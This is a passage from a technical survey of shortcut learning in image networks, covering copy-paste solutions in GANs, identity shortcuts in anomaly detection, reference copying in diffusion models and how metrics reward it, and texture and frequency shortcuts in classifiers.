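In the work on stock shapes, researchers had to infer the rule from scores. Arandjelović and Zisserman (2019), in *Object Discovery with a Copy-Pasting GAN*, could see their generator's shortcuts directly. They wanted a network to find objects in pictures without being told what an object is. Their generator receives a source image s and produces a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The mask controls how much of the source goes into a second image, d:

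composite = m · s + (1 − m) · d

The discriminator then classifies each picture as composite or real. Copying half a chair makes the composite look wrong, so the researchers expected the generator to learn to copy whole objects.

A mask of all ones returns the source image, and a mask of all zeros returns the second image. Both are real pictures, so no discriminator could reliably reject them. Without countermeasures, the generator always ended up at or near one of these solutions.

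Requiring the mask to depend on the source image would not be enough. The generator could set each mask value to a thousandth of the source pixel's brightness, which depends on the source everywhere but leaves the second image almost unchanged. Arandjelović and Zisserman instead apply the same mask to an unrelated image, i:

m · i + (1 − m) · d

The generator is penalised if its mask produces a realistic composite when applied to unrelated pictures. A mask of all ones or all zeros fails this test because it always gives a real picture. A mask that fits a chair should pass, because it should cut an unrelated picture in an odd place.

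The generator then learned another way to copy the source, which the researchers call "copy-all with a twist". The mask was mostly ones, with some zeros along prominent edges in the source image. The resulting small errors were hard to see because they followed existing edges, but they stood out on an unrelated image, so the mask satisfied the new loss. The researchers fixed this by forcing the mask to zero around the border of the picture. Copying nearly everything now leaves a visible frame, but copying nothing does not, so both countermeasures are necessary.

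The next table gives results for coloured squares placed on photographs and for computer-generated scenes of simple objects. A test image counts as a success if the mask overlaps one or more complete objects with an intersection over union above 0.5. Success rates are averages over ten runs, each measured at its best point. A run counts as stable if its final success rate is at least a tenth of its best.

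| Countermeasures | Squares: success | Squares: stable runs | Scenes: success | Scenes: stable runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 20% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Unrelated image | 1.6% | 0% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Border | 51.4% | 0% | 64.9% | 60% |
| Both | 95.6% | 100% | 97.6% | 30% |

With only the border rule, every run on the squares started well but eventually collapsed. Choosing when to stop requires some images with labelled objects, which the method is meant not to need. Even with both countermeasures, most runs on the generated scenes collapsed. Blurring the discriminator's input, which hides faint traces along the cut edges, raised the share of stable runs on these scenes from 30 to 60 per cent.

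A generator that copies nothing also keeps the discriminator from learning anything, because all its supposedly fake images are real. The penalty for universal masks relies on the discriminator, so it stops working too. Arandjelović and Zisserman therefore added fakes made by pasting random polygons from one picture into another. This raised success on the squares from 95.6 to 98.0 per cent but slightly lowered it on the scenes. On more realistic pictures of chairs in front of cluttered photographs, the method found the objects in only 40.3 per cent of cases.

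Copying all of the input or none of it is clearly a shortcut, because it satisfies the adversarial loss but fails on every input. It satisfies the loss because the source images come from the same collection as the real images. In a photo-to-painting network, by contrast, the discriminator could easily reject a photograph returned unchanged.

### Networks that rebuild defects

In factory inspection, copying the input is even harder to rule out, because it is the correct answer on the training images. Defects are rare and varied, so designers often train a network to rebuild images of normal products only. Given an image of a damaged product, the network should produce a normal version, and the difference between the two images marks the damage. But if the network has learned to copy, it rebuilds the damage as well and the difference disappears. *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*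 (You, Cui and colleagues, 2022) calls this the "identical shortcut", and *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes it as learning an identity function.

You et al. found that the problem became much worse when one network had to handle many kinds of product. A simple case helps explain why. Each product is described by two numbers, and the network is a single linear layer with no bias terms. In normal screws the two numbers are always equal, as in (2, 2), so the network can rebuild them perfectly either by replacing both numbers with their average or by copying them. For a damaged screw at (3, 1), averaging gives (2, 2), and the squared error of 2 reveals the damage. Copying gives no error, so the network misses the damage.

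The data might also include bolts, whose numbers are always opposite, as in (2, −2). Averaging turns this bolt into (0, 0). The only linear rule that rebuilds every normal screw and bolt is copying, which also reproduces every defect. A network with non-linear units could learn separate rules for screws and bolts, but copying is easier.

You et al. saw the same pattern in real networks trained on MVTec-AD, a collection of images of 15 kinds of industrial object and surface. The networks reconstruct features that a trained recognition network extracts from each image, rather than its pixels. During training, the error on normal images kept falling, but defect detection peaked and then dropped sharply. When the researchers trained a separate network of the simplest type for each category, detection kept improving as the error fell.

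A designer can't use the peak to decide when to stop, because finding it requires images of defects. Training on synthetic defects is one possible remedy, since copying the input would then no longer minimise the training loss. DRAEM, an earlier method that does this, scored 98.0 with a separate network for each category but 88.1 when a single network covered all 15. These scores are AUROC, the percentage chance that a defective image receives a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so guessing gives 50.

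### Restricting what the network can copy

The remedy that You and colleagues developed, UniAD, relies partly on attention, which builds each output from a weighted average of features at different places in the image. If x holds one row of C features for each place, their layer computes

y = softmax(q xᵀ / √C) x

The softmax turns the matches between q and x into weights. To copy the image, each position would have to put all its weight on itself, so each row of q would have to match the corresponding row of x. But the network learns q in training and then uses the same q for every image, so q should match normal features well and unfamiliar defects badly. You et al. call this analysis rough because it covers only a single layer, and their ordinary attention network still learned to copy to some extent.

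They therefore use a learned q in every layer of the part that rebuilds the features. They also prevent each place from using its own features or those of its close neighbours, and they add noise to the features during training. The scores on MVTec-AD, with one network for all 15 categories, were:

| Network | Detecting defective images | Locating the defects |
|---|---|---|
| No learned q | 69.5 | 79.4 |
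| Learned q in one layer | 87.6 | 92.8 |
| Learned q in every layer | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| All three changes | 96.5 | 96.8 |

Separate UniAD networks for each category scored 96.6 for detection, so combining the categories barely lowered the score. Blocking only a place's own features gave 94.6, compared with 96.5 for blocking a 7 by 7 square of places, presumably because neighbouring features are similar enough to copy from. *Continuous Memory Representation for Anomaly Detection* criticises q for staying the same whatever kind of object the image shows.

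*Dinomaly* (2024) repeats the common view that training on varied images leads a network to generalise to patterns it has not seen, including defects. Its system randomly removes features at the network's bottleneck. Tang, Hu and colleagues argue in *ShortcutBreaker* (2025, preprint revised March 2026) that such noise is less effective on highly varied images, because training on them makes a network robust to noise. They illustrate the shortcut on Real-IAD, a set of 30 kinds of object photographed from five angles. A network without any safeguard had almost no training error, and its average anomaly score was 0.024 for normal images and 0.029 for defective ones.

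Their main remedy is a narrower bottleneck. One part of the network, f, squeezes d numbers into k, with k smaller than d, and another part, g, expands them again. If the two copied every possible input, then g(f(x)) = x for all x, and taking derivatives of both sides gives

J_g J_f = I

The right-hand side has rank d, meaning it preserves d independent directions. The left-hand side passes through only k numbers, so its rank is at most k, and the two sides cannot be equal.

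The proof rules out exact copying of every possible input, but the network can still copy some defects. In the screw example, averaging uses a bottleneck of one number. It exposes the damage at (3, 1), but would leave a defective screw at (9, 9) unchanged, even if no normal screw had values above 3. Tang and colleagues rely on training to keep the directions needed for normal images. They report that the bottleneck raises anomaly scores slightly for normal images and much more for defective ones.

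Tang and colleagues also replace attention with a filter that mixes features from across the image. Its weights stay fixed after training, so they cannot adapt to a defect. During training, the researchers set each location's weight on itself to zero and randomly remove other weights. On Real-IAD, the bottleneck alone raised the AUROC from 84.7 to 88.7, the filter alone raised it to 85.3, and the two together raised it to 90.8. The older remedies scored 87.6 with UniAD's noise and 88.5 with Dinomaly's random removal, although the paper's text wrongly describes the 87.6 as a drop. The paper does not make clear whether those two versions included the new filter, so the comparison is less certain.

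The full system, ShortcutBreaker, compares with UniAD as follows:

| Images | UniAD | ShortcutBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD, 15 categories | 96.5 | 99.8 |
| ViSA, 12 categories | 88.8 | 98.7 |
| Real-IAD, 30 categories | 83.0 | 90.8 |
| Brain, liver and retina scans | 78.5 | 87.6 |

Dinomaly was already close on the two easier sets, scoring 99.6 on MVTec-AD and 98.7 on ViSA. On Real-IAD, ShortcutBreaker averaged 78.7 across all seven measures of detection and location, and Dinomaly averaged 77.0.

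Much of ShortcutBreaker's improvement over UniAD is unrelated to preventing copying. ShortcutBreaker starts from features produced by a newer recognition network, and even without any safeguard against copying, it scored 98.6 on MVTec-AD and 84.7 on Real-IAD. AUROC depends only on the order of the anomaly scores, so a network that copies almost perfectly can still do well if its small remaining errors are usually larger for defects.

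A factory would also have to choose one rejection threshold for all its products, which is harder when different products have different typical errors. According to *Absolute-Unified Multi-Class Anomaly Detection via Class-Agnostic Distribution Alignment* (2024), earlier methods for many categories were all tested on one category at a time, and their results dropped noticeably when the test mixed the categories. For example, if normal screws score about 0.03 and damaged bottles score 0.02, a system may rank screws and bottles correctly within each category and still reject good screws before broken bottles.

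## Copying the reference image in diffusion models

People often give a diffusion model a photograph of someone and ask for a new picture of the same person, for example laughing on a beach. Some models reproduce the face almost unchanged, with the same expression, angle and lighting. Researchers call this copy-paste. During training, copying the reference often produces the correct output.

### Why pasting lowers the loss

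In training, a diffusion model receives an image x₀ mixed with random noise ε:

x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + tε

The noise level t runs from 0 (the clean image) to 1 (pure noise). In flow matching, the version that many recent systems use, the network v learns to predict the difference between the noise and the image:

L = E[ ‖v(x_t, t, c) − (ε − x₀)‖² ]

The condition c, which guides each step of noise removal, can be a text prompt, a picture or both.

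A model conditioned on a reference image needs an encoder that turns the image into tokens, which are lists of numbers that each describe a small patch. *Learning an Image Editing Model without Image Editing Pairs* (Kumari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a common design that joins these tokens to those of the noisy image in one sequence. Attention layers can then carry detail from any patch of the reference image to any patch of the new one. Other designs supply only a summary of the reference image, such as the 512 numbers that a face-recognition network computes for a face.

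Finding two photographs of the same subject takes effort, so developers often crop the reference from x₀ itself. This gives the answer away. Rearranging the first formula gives

ε − x₀ = (x_t − x₀)/t

The network receives x_t and t, so wherever the crop shows x₀, it can calculate the correct prediction. Take a pixel with x₀ = 0.8, ε = −0.5 and t = 0.9. The network receives x_t = 0.08 − 0.45 = −0.37, and (−0.37 − 0.8)/0.9 = −1.3, which equals ε − x₀. Inside the cropped area, the loss can fall to zero at every noise level even if the network has learned nothing about how the subject looks from another angle.

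*Paint by Example* (Yang and colleagues, 2022) is an early description of the problem. The task is to replace a masked part of one picture with an object from another. No large collection of such edits existed, so the obvious training method was to cut an object out of a picture and have the network put it back. A network trained this way did well on the training set but produced unnatural pasted patches when the reference came from a different picture. The network "simply learns to copy and paste the reference object" (2023 conference version).

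Yang and colleagues added an information bottleneck, which compresses the reference so that the network has to redraw the object instead of copying its pixels. They also used augmentations, which randomly change the reference so that it doesn't fit the hole exactly. Both make x₀ harder to recover from the reference. A bottleneck can also discard detail the user wanted to keep, such as a scar or the lettering on a bottle.

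### A score for copy-paste

Researchers usually judged generated faces by how closely they resembled the reference. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *WithAnyone* that an exact copy gets the highest possible score, even if the prompt asked for a different expression. They built MultiID-Bench, a set of 435 test cases. Each case has a real photograph of one to four people, a separate reference photograph of each person, and a prompt describing the real photograph. A system receives the references and the prompt, and the real photograph shows one correct result.

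Face-recognition networks turn each face into a list of numbers. Call these lists r for the reference, t for the true photograph and g for the generated face. The similarity between two faces is the cosine of the angle θ between their lists, averaged over three recognition networks. The copy-paste score is

M = (θ_gt − θ_gr) / max(θ_tr, η)

where η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The score is positive if the generated face is closer to the reference than to the true photograph. It ranges from −1 to 1, because the difference between two sides of a triangle cannot exceed the third side.

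Suppose that the reference and the true photograph are 60 degrees apart, a similarity of 0.50. If the generated face is 30 degrees from the reference and 50 degrees from the true photograph, the score is (50 − 30)/60 = 0.33. The table compares this face with four others:

| Generated face | Similarity to reference | Similarity to true photograph | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the reference | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
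| 30° from the reference, 50° from the true photograph | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| 40° from each | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |
| Exact match with the true photograph | 0.50 | 1.00 | −1 |
| A stranger, 90° from each | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The exact copy ranks first by similarity to the reference but fourth by similarity to the true photograph, because the two photographs differ in pose, light and expression. Xu and colleagues therefore use similarity to the true photograph as their main measure.

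Copying still scores well on that measure. In the single-person tests, the references had an average similarity of 0.521 to the true photographs, while the best system reached 0.464. A program that always returned the reference face would therefore have beaten every system on the main measure. The copy-paste score would detect such a program, but it also gives zero to an image of a stranger, which looks harmless. Xu and colleagues therefore rank systems on copying only if their outputs' similarity to the true photograph is above 0.40, or 0.35 for groups.

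A test on animals and cars has the same weakness. Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-Personalization Rank*, use each generated picture to search a gallery of real photographs, typically ten each of ten similar subjects. A picture of a particular zebra scores well if other photographs of that zebra come first in the results, so a generic zebra with the wrong stripes scores badly. In their animal tests, real photographs scored about 79 per cent and generated pictures about 35. The gallery contains none of the reference photographs, but pasted subjects received almost perfect scores because a pasted zebra has the right stripes. Kilrain and colleagues recommend checking separately whether the picture follows the instructions.

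The copy-paste score may change only slightly when a model copies a smile, because developers train face-recognition networks to ignore pose, expression and lighting as far as possible. Dividing by θ_tr also exaggerates small differences when the reference and the true photograph are alike. A generated face 50 degrees from the true photograph and 45 degrees from the reference scores 0.08 if the photograph and the reference are 60 degrees apart, but 0.5 if they are 10 degrees apart.

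Xu and colleagues compared the score with the judgements of ten people, who ranked 230 groups of generated pictures. The correlation was 0.44. This suggests that the score partly reflects what people recognise as copying, but the correlation is too weak for the score to establish small differences between systems.

### How image generators scored

The table shows single-person results. The AnyPhoto figures come from *AnyPhoto* (Yuan, 2026), and the others come from Xu and colleagues, who developed WithAnyone. GPT-4o, Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.1 Kontext are general-purpose image generators or editors that were current in 2025.

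| System | Similarity to true photograph | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantID | 0.464 | 0.734 | 0.337 |
| WithAnyone | 0.460 | 0.578 | 0.144 |
| UMO | 0.458 | 0.732 | 0.359 |
| DreamO | 0.454 | 0.694 | 0.303 |
| PuLID | 0.452 | 0.705 | 0.315 |
| AnyPhoto | 0.448 | 0.600 | 0.176 |
| GPT-4o | 0.425 | 0.579 | 0.178 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 0.324 | 0.409 | 0.093 |
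| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.324 | 0.408 | 0.099 |
| Exact copy of the reference | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

The faces generated by InstantID, UMO and WithAnyone are almost equally close to the true photograph, but those from InstantID and UMO are much closer to the reference. The two editors copy little, mainly because the faces they generate don't closely resemble either photograph.

Xu and colleagues plotted each system's similarity to the true photograph against its copying and found that most systems lay near a single curve, on which copying rose with similarity. They took this as a sign that many systems raise their similarity by replicating the reference. But the geometry alone would produce such a curve. In the 60-degree example, a face that starts as a stranger's and moves steadily towards the reference also rises from 0 to 0.50 in similarity to the true photograph. WithAnyone matters because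 it lies off the curve, copying less than half as much as InstantID at nearly the same similarity.

Among the systems that Xu and colleagues tested on pictures of two people, WithAnyone had the highest similarity to the true photograph (0.405) and a copy-paste score of 0.161. UniPortrait had the second-highest similarity (0.367) and a copy-paste score of 0.254. Every figure reported for OmniGen is the same for two people as for three or four, presumably by mistake, so its group results are unreliable.

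GPT-4o did surprisingly well on images with three or four people. Its similarity was 0.445 to the true photograph and 0.484 to the references, with a copy-paste score of only 0.048. Many of these photographs come from television series, and Xu and colleagues suspect that the casts appeared in GPT-4o's training data. In one case, it added a character from the series who was not in any reference. They exclude GPT-4o's result from the ranking but argue that it supports their copy-paste score, because a model that has already learned a face can produce an image that resembles both photographs without copying either.

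The order is different on OmniContext, where a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about pictures) rates the results. OmniGen2 scored 8.34 out of 10, WithAnyone 6.52 and InstantID 4.35. According to Xu and colleagues, such models are poor at telling individuals apart and give more weight to pose, expression and background. Face-recognition scores have the opposite bias. They also somewhat favour WithAnyone, because its training includes a loss based on ArcFace, one of the three recognition networks used to compute those scores.

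### Training with two different photographs

The most direct remedy is to stop cropping the reference from the target. Xu and colleagues collected about 500,000 group photographs of celebrities, with hundreds of pictures of each person. They first trained their model, WithAnyone, for 60,000 steps to reproduce the image the reference came from. For the next 30,000 steps, half the examples used one photograph as the reference and a different photograph of the same person as the target. On those examples, a network that pastes the reference face gets the expression and angle wrong, which raises its loss.

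To test this change, they continued training one copy of the model with separate photographs and another with the original method. The copy-paste score was 0.161 with separate photographs and 0.239 without them. Similarity to the true photograph was almost the same (0.405 against 0.406), while similarity to the reference fell from 0.625 to 0.551. The two versions differed only in their training pairs, so this is good evidence that the pairs cause part of the copying.

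One loss in WithAnyone pulls each generated face towards the right person and pushes it away from other people. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of other people from 63 to 4,096, similarity to the true photograph rose from 0.368 to 0.405, but the copy-paste score also rose, from 0.074 to 0.161. The stronger identity loss therefore followed the usual trade-off between similarity and copying, whereas using separate photographs reduced copying without reducing similarity.

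Yuan's AnyPhoto pastes each reference face onto a blank canvas at the place where it should appear in the new picture, then gives the network the tokens from that area. This controls position well but makes copying especially easy. Yuan added the parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on groups of three or four:

| Version | Similarity to true photograph | Similarity to reference | Copy-paste score |
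|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.002 |
| With faces placed on the canvas | 0.486 | 0.821 | 0.483 |
| With identity modulation | 0.494 | 0.836 | 0.518 |
| With replaced and degraded references | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.071 |
| With a face-similarity loss (full system) | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.186 |
| Full system without identity modulation | 0.365 | 0.583 | 0.276 |

The version that copied most also had the highest similarity to the true photograph, so anyone choosing by that measure alone would have picked it. But when the prompt specified a line drawing, the face stayed photographic and looked like a patch stuck onto the drawing. The pasted face is clearly a shortcut, because the network did well on its training loss but failed on an ordinary request.

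Yuan then replaced some references with other photographs of the same person, gradually raising the probability of replacement from 0 to 0.5, and blurred or recoloured the pasted faces. This stopped most of the copying, but the generated faces no longer resembled the right people. The network can't learn from the pixel loss which features of a face stay the same across photographs. Because Yuan introduced the replacement and the blurring or recolouring together, it is impossible to tell from this test which reduced the copying.

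A further loss restored much of the resemblance. During training, the network's prediction gives a rough estimate of the finished image, x̂₀ = x_t − tv. Yuan cuts each face out of this estimate and compares it with the reference, using ArcFace:

L_face = average of 1 − cos(e_reference, e_generated)

ArcFace produces the lists e, and should produce similar lists for any two photographs of the same person. The network can now lower its loss by preserving the features that identify the person, even if it doesn't match every pixel.

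Identity modulation, which uses the ArcFace list to adjust how strongly the network processes each face, slightly increased copying when training rewarded only pixel reproduction (from 0.483 to 0.518). In the full system, it reduced copying from 0.276 to 0.186. It seems to amplify whichever features the loss rewards, so architecture alone does not explain the pasted faces.

Yuan reports that AnyPhoto reduces copying, especially in larger groups of people, but the comparison with WithAnyone does not support this. For three or four people, AnyPhoto is slightly closer to the true photograph (0.424 against 0.414) but copies slightly more (0.186 against 0.171). For one or two people, WithAnyone is better on both measures.

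*CanvasComposer* (2025) also places people on a canvas, but takes its training references from several photographs of the same scene. One photograph is the target, and each person's reference can come from a different one of the others. The people on the canvas then differ in pose and lighting, so the network cannot reproduce the target by pasting them all in place.

### Is fine detail responsible?

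*MorphSIG* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent copying during image generation without changing the model's weights, since retraining a large model is expensive. It attributes the copying to a "high-frequency shortcut", in which sharp edges in the reference fix the subject's pose too early. CycleGAN also hid data in fine detail, but here the edges are visible parts of the reference.

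Diffusion models usually set the broad layout first and add detail later. In attention, each patch of the new image compares its query, a list of numbers, with a key for each patch of the reference, and takes more information from the closest matches. Yan and colleagues found that in the early steps, the queries strongly matched the keys of edges and contours. The text prompt had less influence in these steps, so a seated person tended to stay seated even if the prompt described someone running.

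Their remedy alters the reference keys, M, during the first fifth of the steps:

M_new = M_low + P(M − M_low)

M_low is a blurred version of the keys, and P cuts the remaining fine detail into blocks and shuffles them. This keeps the detail available, but the outline no longer shows where an arm should go. Blurring alone removed about 20 per cent of the keys' overall strength and made the subject harder to recognise. Later, a second component matches parts of the new picture to parts of the reference and transfers detail between them, much as a video model carries a face from one frame to the next.

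They applied both components to FLUX.2-Klein-4B, a recent image generator. On ViStoryBench, a set of 1,317 story-illustration cases, the copy-paste score fell from 0.537 to 0.516. This was the lowest of ten systems, but all ten scored between 0.516 and 0.548. These scores are not comparable with those from MultiID-Bench. In a user test, 20 people chose MorphSIG's pictures in 26 per cent of cases and the unmodified model's in 23 per cent.

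Yan and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the frequency step. In the table, variety is the Inception Score, which rises when pictures are both recognisable and different from one another. The identity scores for the unmodified model and the full system (0.629) are each the average of that model's two published identity scores.

| Version | Identity | Variety | Match with prompt |
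|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified FLUX.2 | 0.607 | 10.97 | 2.52 |
| MorphSIG without the frequency step | 0.614 | 13.41 | 2.37 |
| Without shuffled detail | 0.556 | 13.64 | 2.72 |
| Fine detail only | 0.485 | 12.81 | 1.92 |
| Full MorphSIG | 0.629 | 13.88 | 2.58 |

Variety rose by 2.91 points in total, and by 2.44 points without the frequency step. Most of the improvement must therefore come from the component that transfers detail, which Yan and colleagues designed to preserve identity rather than to allow different poses. They do not report copy-paste scores for these reduced versions, so the table does not show how much copying the frequency step prevents.

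The match with the prompt supports their explanation better. It was worst when the network received only fine detail and best when the shuffled detail was missing, as one would expect if sharp edges compete with the prompt. But the version without that detail was also much worse at preserving identity, so the same signals seem to contribute to both the copied pose and the likeness.

### Videos that barely move

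An image-to-video model animates a still photograph, which becomes the first frame. At high noise levels, the video being denoised contains little usable information, but the first frame is sharp and resembles the frames that follow. If only 5 per cent of the pixels change during a clip, repeating the first frame correctly predicts the other 95 per cent. The model can learn to rely so heavily on the photograph that its videos hardly move.

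In 2024, Zhao and colleagues named this problem in *Identifying and Solving Conditional Image Leakage in Image-to-Video Diffusion Model*. One of their remedies adds noise to the reference image during training, with more noise at the stages where the video is noisiest. The image then contains less information about the target video at the stages where the model would otherwise depend on it most.

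Repeating the first frame is a less complete shortcut than pasting a crop, because it leaves an error wherever something in the real video moved.

A model that copies the reference image can score well on subject consistency, because the subject never changes. *AnyID* (2026) compares systems that generate videos of a given subject. SkyReels-A2 had the highest score for subject consistency, which the paper attributes to copy-paste.

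### Edits that change nothing

In image editing, most of the picture should stay as it is. If the request is to turn a red car blue, the road and the houses should not change. A model that returns the photograph unchanged therefore gets most of the pixels right, and may score well on a metric that averages over all of them.

Suppose the instruction is to paint a car blue, the car covers 4 per cent of the picture, and its pixels should change by 50 brightness levels. Returning the photograph unchanged gives an average error of 2 levels. A system that paints the car blue but redraws the whole picture with an average error of 3 levels scores worse, even though it followed the instruction.

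Kumari and colleagues avoid this by checking two things separately. They train an editor without examples of correct edits, using a vision-language model to answer yes or no to two questions: whether the result follows the instruction, and whether everything else is the same. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the model assigns to the desired answers, the loss is

L = −log p₁ − log p₂

Copying the photograph unchanged might give p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.99, for a loss of 3.92. Redrawing everything, with a blue car in a completely different street, might give p₁ = 0.95 and p₂ = 0.05, for a loss of 3.05. A good edit with 0.90 on both questions has a much lower loss of 0.21.

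The first question is essential because training starts with copying. For the first few iterations, Kumari and colleagues train the network only to reproduce the source photograph, which stabilises training and teaches the network to preserve the photograph's content. They then switch to the two questions. If the vision-language model failed to notice small edits, the network would have little reason to stop copying.

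### When the user wants a copy

Some requests require more copying than others. A person who asks for a portrait in a new setting may want to keep a hairstyle, glasses or a necklace. Xu and colleagues let the user control how much WithAnyone copies by adjusting the weights of two encoders. ArcFace mainly captures the features that identify a face, while SigLIP, a general image encoder, also captures hair and accessories. Giving SigLIP more weight increased both the copy-paste score and the similarity to the reference.

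A single score cannot separate wanted copying from unwanted copying. If the reference shows a neutral face, a nearly identical face is a reasonable output for the prompt "in a library" but wrong for "laughing in a library". Xu and colleagues found that several face-preserving systems could not make a neutral face smile or turn the head when prompted to.

A fairer test would change only the prompt, asking for the person in the reference image smiling, frowning and in profile. People could then judge whether each change appeared and whether the face still belonged to the same person. A system that gives similar portraits for "in a library" and "in a garden" might be keeping what the user supplied, but if its portraits also stay the same for "smiling" and "frowning", it is copying the reference where the user asked for a change.

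## Shortcut learning in other networks

A diffusion model that pastes its reference image does well in training because the reference reveals the answer. Image classifiers also use such clues. Geirhos and colleagues describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did much worse on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token on the scan, and to predict pneumonia from how common it was there.

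### Why a good test score is not enough

Suppose half the scans come from hospital A, where 80 per cent of patients have pneumonia, and half from hospital B, where 10 per cent do. A network that labels every scan from A "pneumonia" and every scan from B "healthy" is right 80 per cent of the time at A and 90 per cent at B, or 85 per cent overall.

Researchers usually test a network on images set aside at random from the collection it was trained on. Here, those images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so the network that relies on the token scores 85 per cent again. A network that examines the lungs and makes mistakes in 15 per cent of cases gets the same score. At a third hospital, where the scans have no familiar token and half the patients have pneumonia, the lung network may still score 85 per cent, but the token network drops to 50.

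This is why Geirhos and colleagues argue that a test on data from the training distribution cannot show whether a network has learned a shortcut or the intended rule. Testing on more scans from A and B would only make the 85 per cent figure more precise.

The argument applies only to the overall score. Within hospital A, the token rule gives sick and healthy patients the same answer, so breaking the results down by hospital would reveal the rule. But this works only if someone suspects that the hospital matters and the cue sometimes predicts the wrong answer. In the star-and-moon example, position predicted the shape every time, so no breakdown of the ordinary test images could have revealed the shortcut.

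In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to every training image, and the patch's position identified the image's category. On four datasets of small images, including MNIST, networks scored almost perfectly when the test images had the patch and much lower without it. Vision transformers lost the most accuracy and convolutional networks the least. That ranking may not hold for other cues, because a convolution applies the same weights everywhere, which makes position in particular hard to use.

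### Shortcuts made of waves

Some cues are much harder to notice than a white patch. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, looked for them in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves, and searched for small sets of waves that were enough for a network to recognise a category:

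1. Divide the waves into blocks and draw many random selections, each containing 60 per cent of the blocks.
2. Filter training images so that only the selected waves remain, and measure the network's loss for each category.
3. Keep the selections with the lowest loss and search within them again, using smaller blocks.

Each of the six rounds of filtering keeps 60 per cent of the waves, so about 5 per cent remain. A small network, ResNet18, recognised 66 per cent of ordinary photographs of window screens but 94 per cent of the filtered ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network relied mainly on the remaining waves.

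The 94 per cent figure needs some caution, because a filter that keeps only a few waves can give any photograph a regular pattern, and a window screen is a regular grid. The figure covers only pictures of window screens, so we can't tell from it whether the network would also classify filtered pictures of dogs as window screens.

Categories with these shortcuts were recognised better than the others in new photographs and in photographs spoiled by noise or blur, but did worse in a set of cartoons, paintings and toys. Wang and colleagues explain that most of the shortcuts correspond to textures, which are preserved better under blur than when an image is redrawn as a cartoon. A test on unfamiliar images can therefore miss a shortcut if those images still contain the cue.

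CCT, a compact transformer, relied on frequency shortcuts the most, but it was also more robust than ResNet50. The two networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary photographs (80.6 and 80.1 per cent), but on corrupted ones CCT scored 57.7 per cent and ResNet50 48.9. A few frequencies can be enough for a network to recognise an image even if it also uses other information. If the designers only care about photographs, many of these cues would not count as shortcuts under the definition used for translation networks.

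*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the reverse problem. In tasks where networks are meant to use fine texture, such as classifying tissue samples, fabrics and types of ground, they relied mostly on a few of the lowest spatial frequencies, which carry shading and other smooth variation. When the researchers removed these frequencies from the training and test images and trained new networks, accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on ordinary images and up to 40 per cent on images with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday objects, it rose by only 0.6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.3.

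Texture can be a shortcut when designers want a network to recognise objects by shape, but it is the intended evidence when they want it to classify fabric. Copying in image-to-image translation can likewise be a shortcut or the intended behaviour, depending on the task.

The gain on ordinary images doesn't fit the standard account, in which a shortcut does well on those images. This fault is closer to what Geirhos and colleagues call overfitting. Şirin and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of a shortcut is broader. They also report that large pretrained networks can have the same weakness.

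### Is texture bias real?

The best-known example of a shortcut in classifiers is a reliance on texture, though this example is disputed. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. People mostly classified the images by shape, while convolutional networks trained on ImageNet mostly classified them by texture.

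*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises three objections to the experiment. The added textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They filled the background as well as the object, so texture took up more of the picture. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. A ResNet50 with basic training kept 80 per cent when a filter smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up smaller parts of the object, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. A ResNet50 with modern training kept 62 per cent on the same 6 by 6 test, so the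 weakness does not come from the architecture alone.

The shuffling result is strong evidence against the idea that these networks only count patches of texture, because each tile keeps its texture when it moves. The evidence that texture matters little is weaker, because a fair comparison would remove equal amounts of texture and shape. By the researchers' measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about half of the texture, while shuffling left only 18 per cent of the shape.

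Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the original test's scoring. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture, so a network that identifies 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80 and 20 per cent.

The test also considers only a few of the categories a network knows. With all the categories allowed, convolutional networks identified 4 per cent of the shapes and 21 per cent of the textures on average, which implies a shape bias of 16 per cent. With the restricted list, they identified 20 and 30 per cent, which implies a shape bias of 40 per cent. People had trouble with the pictures too. Their agreement was 0.73 for the shapes and only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0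 is chance.

Kim and colleagues built a new test from clearer pictures that each show either a shape or a texture. Convolutional networks identified 46 per cent of the shapes and 63 per cent of the textures. But the two sets contain different objects, such as clocks and hourglasses for shape and strawberries and brain coral for texture, so part of the gap may come from the choice of objects.

This undermines the general claim that convolutional networks are inherently biased toward texture, but it does not contradict the finding that some categories have texture shortcuts.

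### Shortcuts without labels

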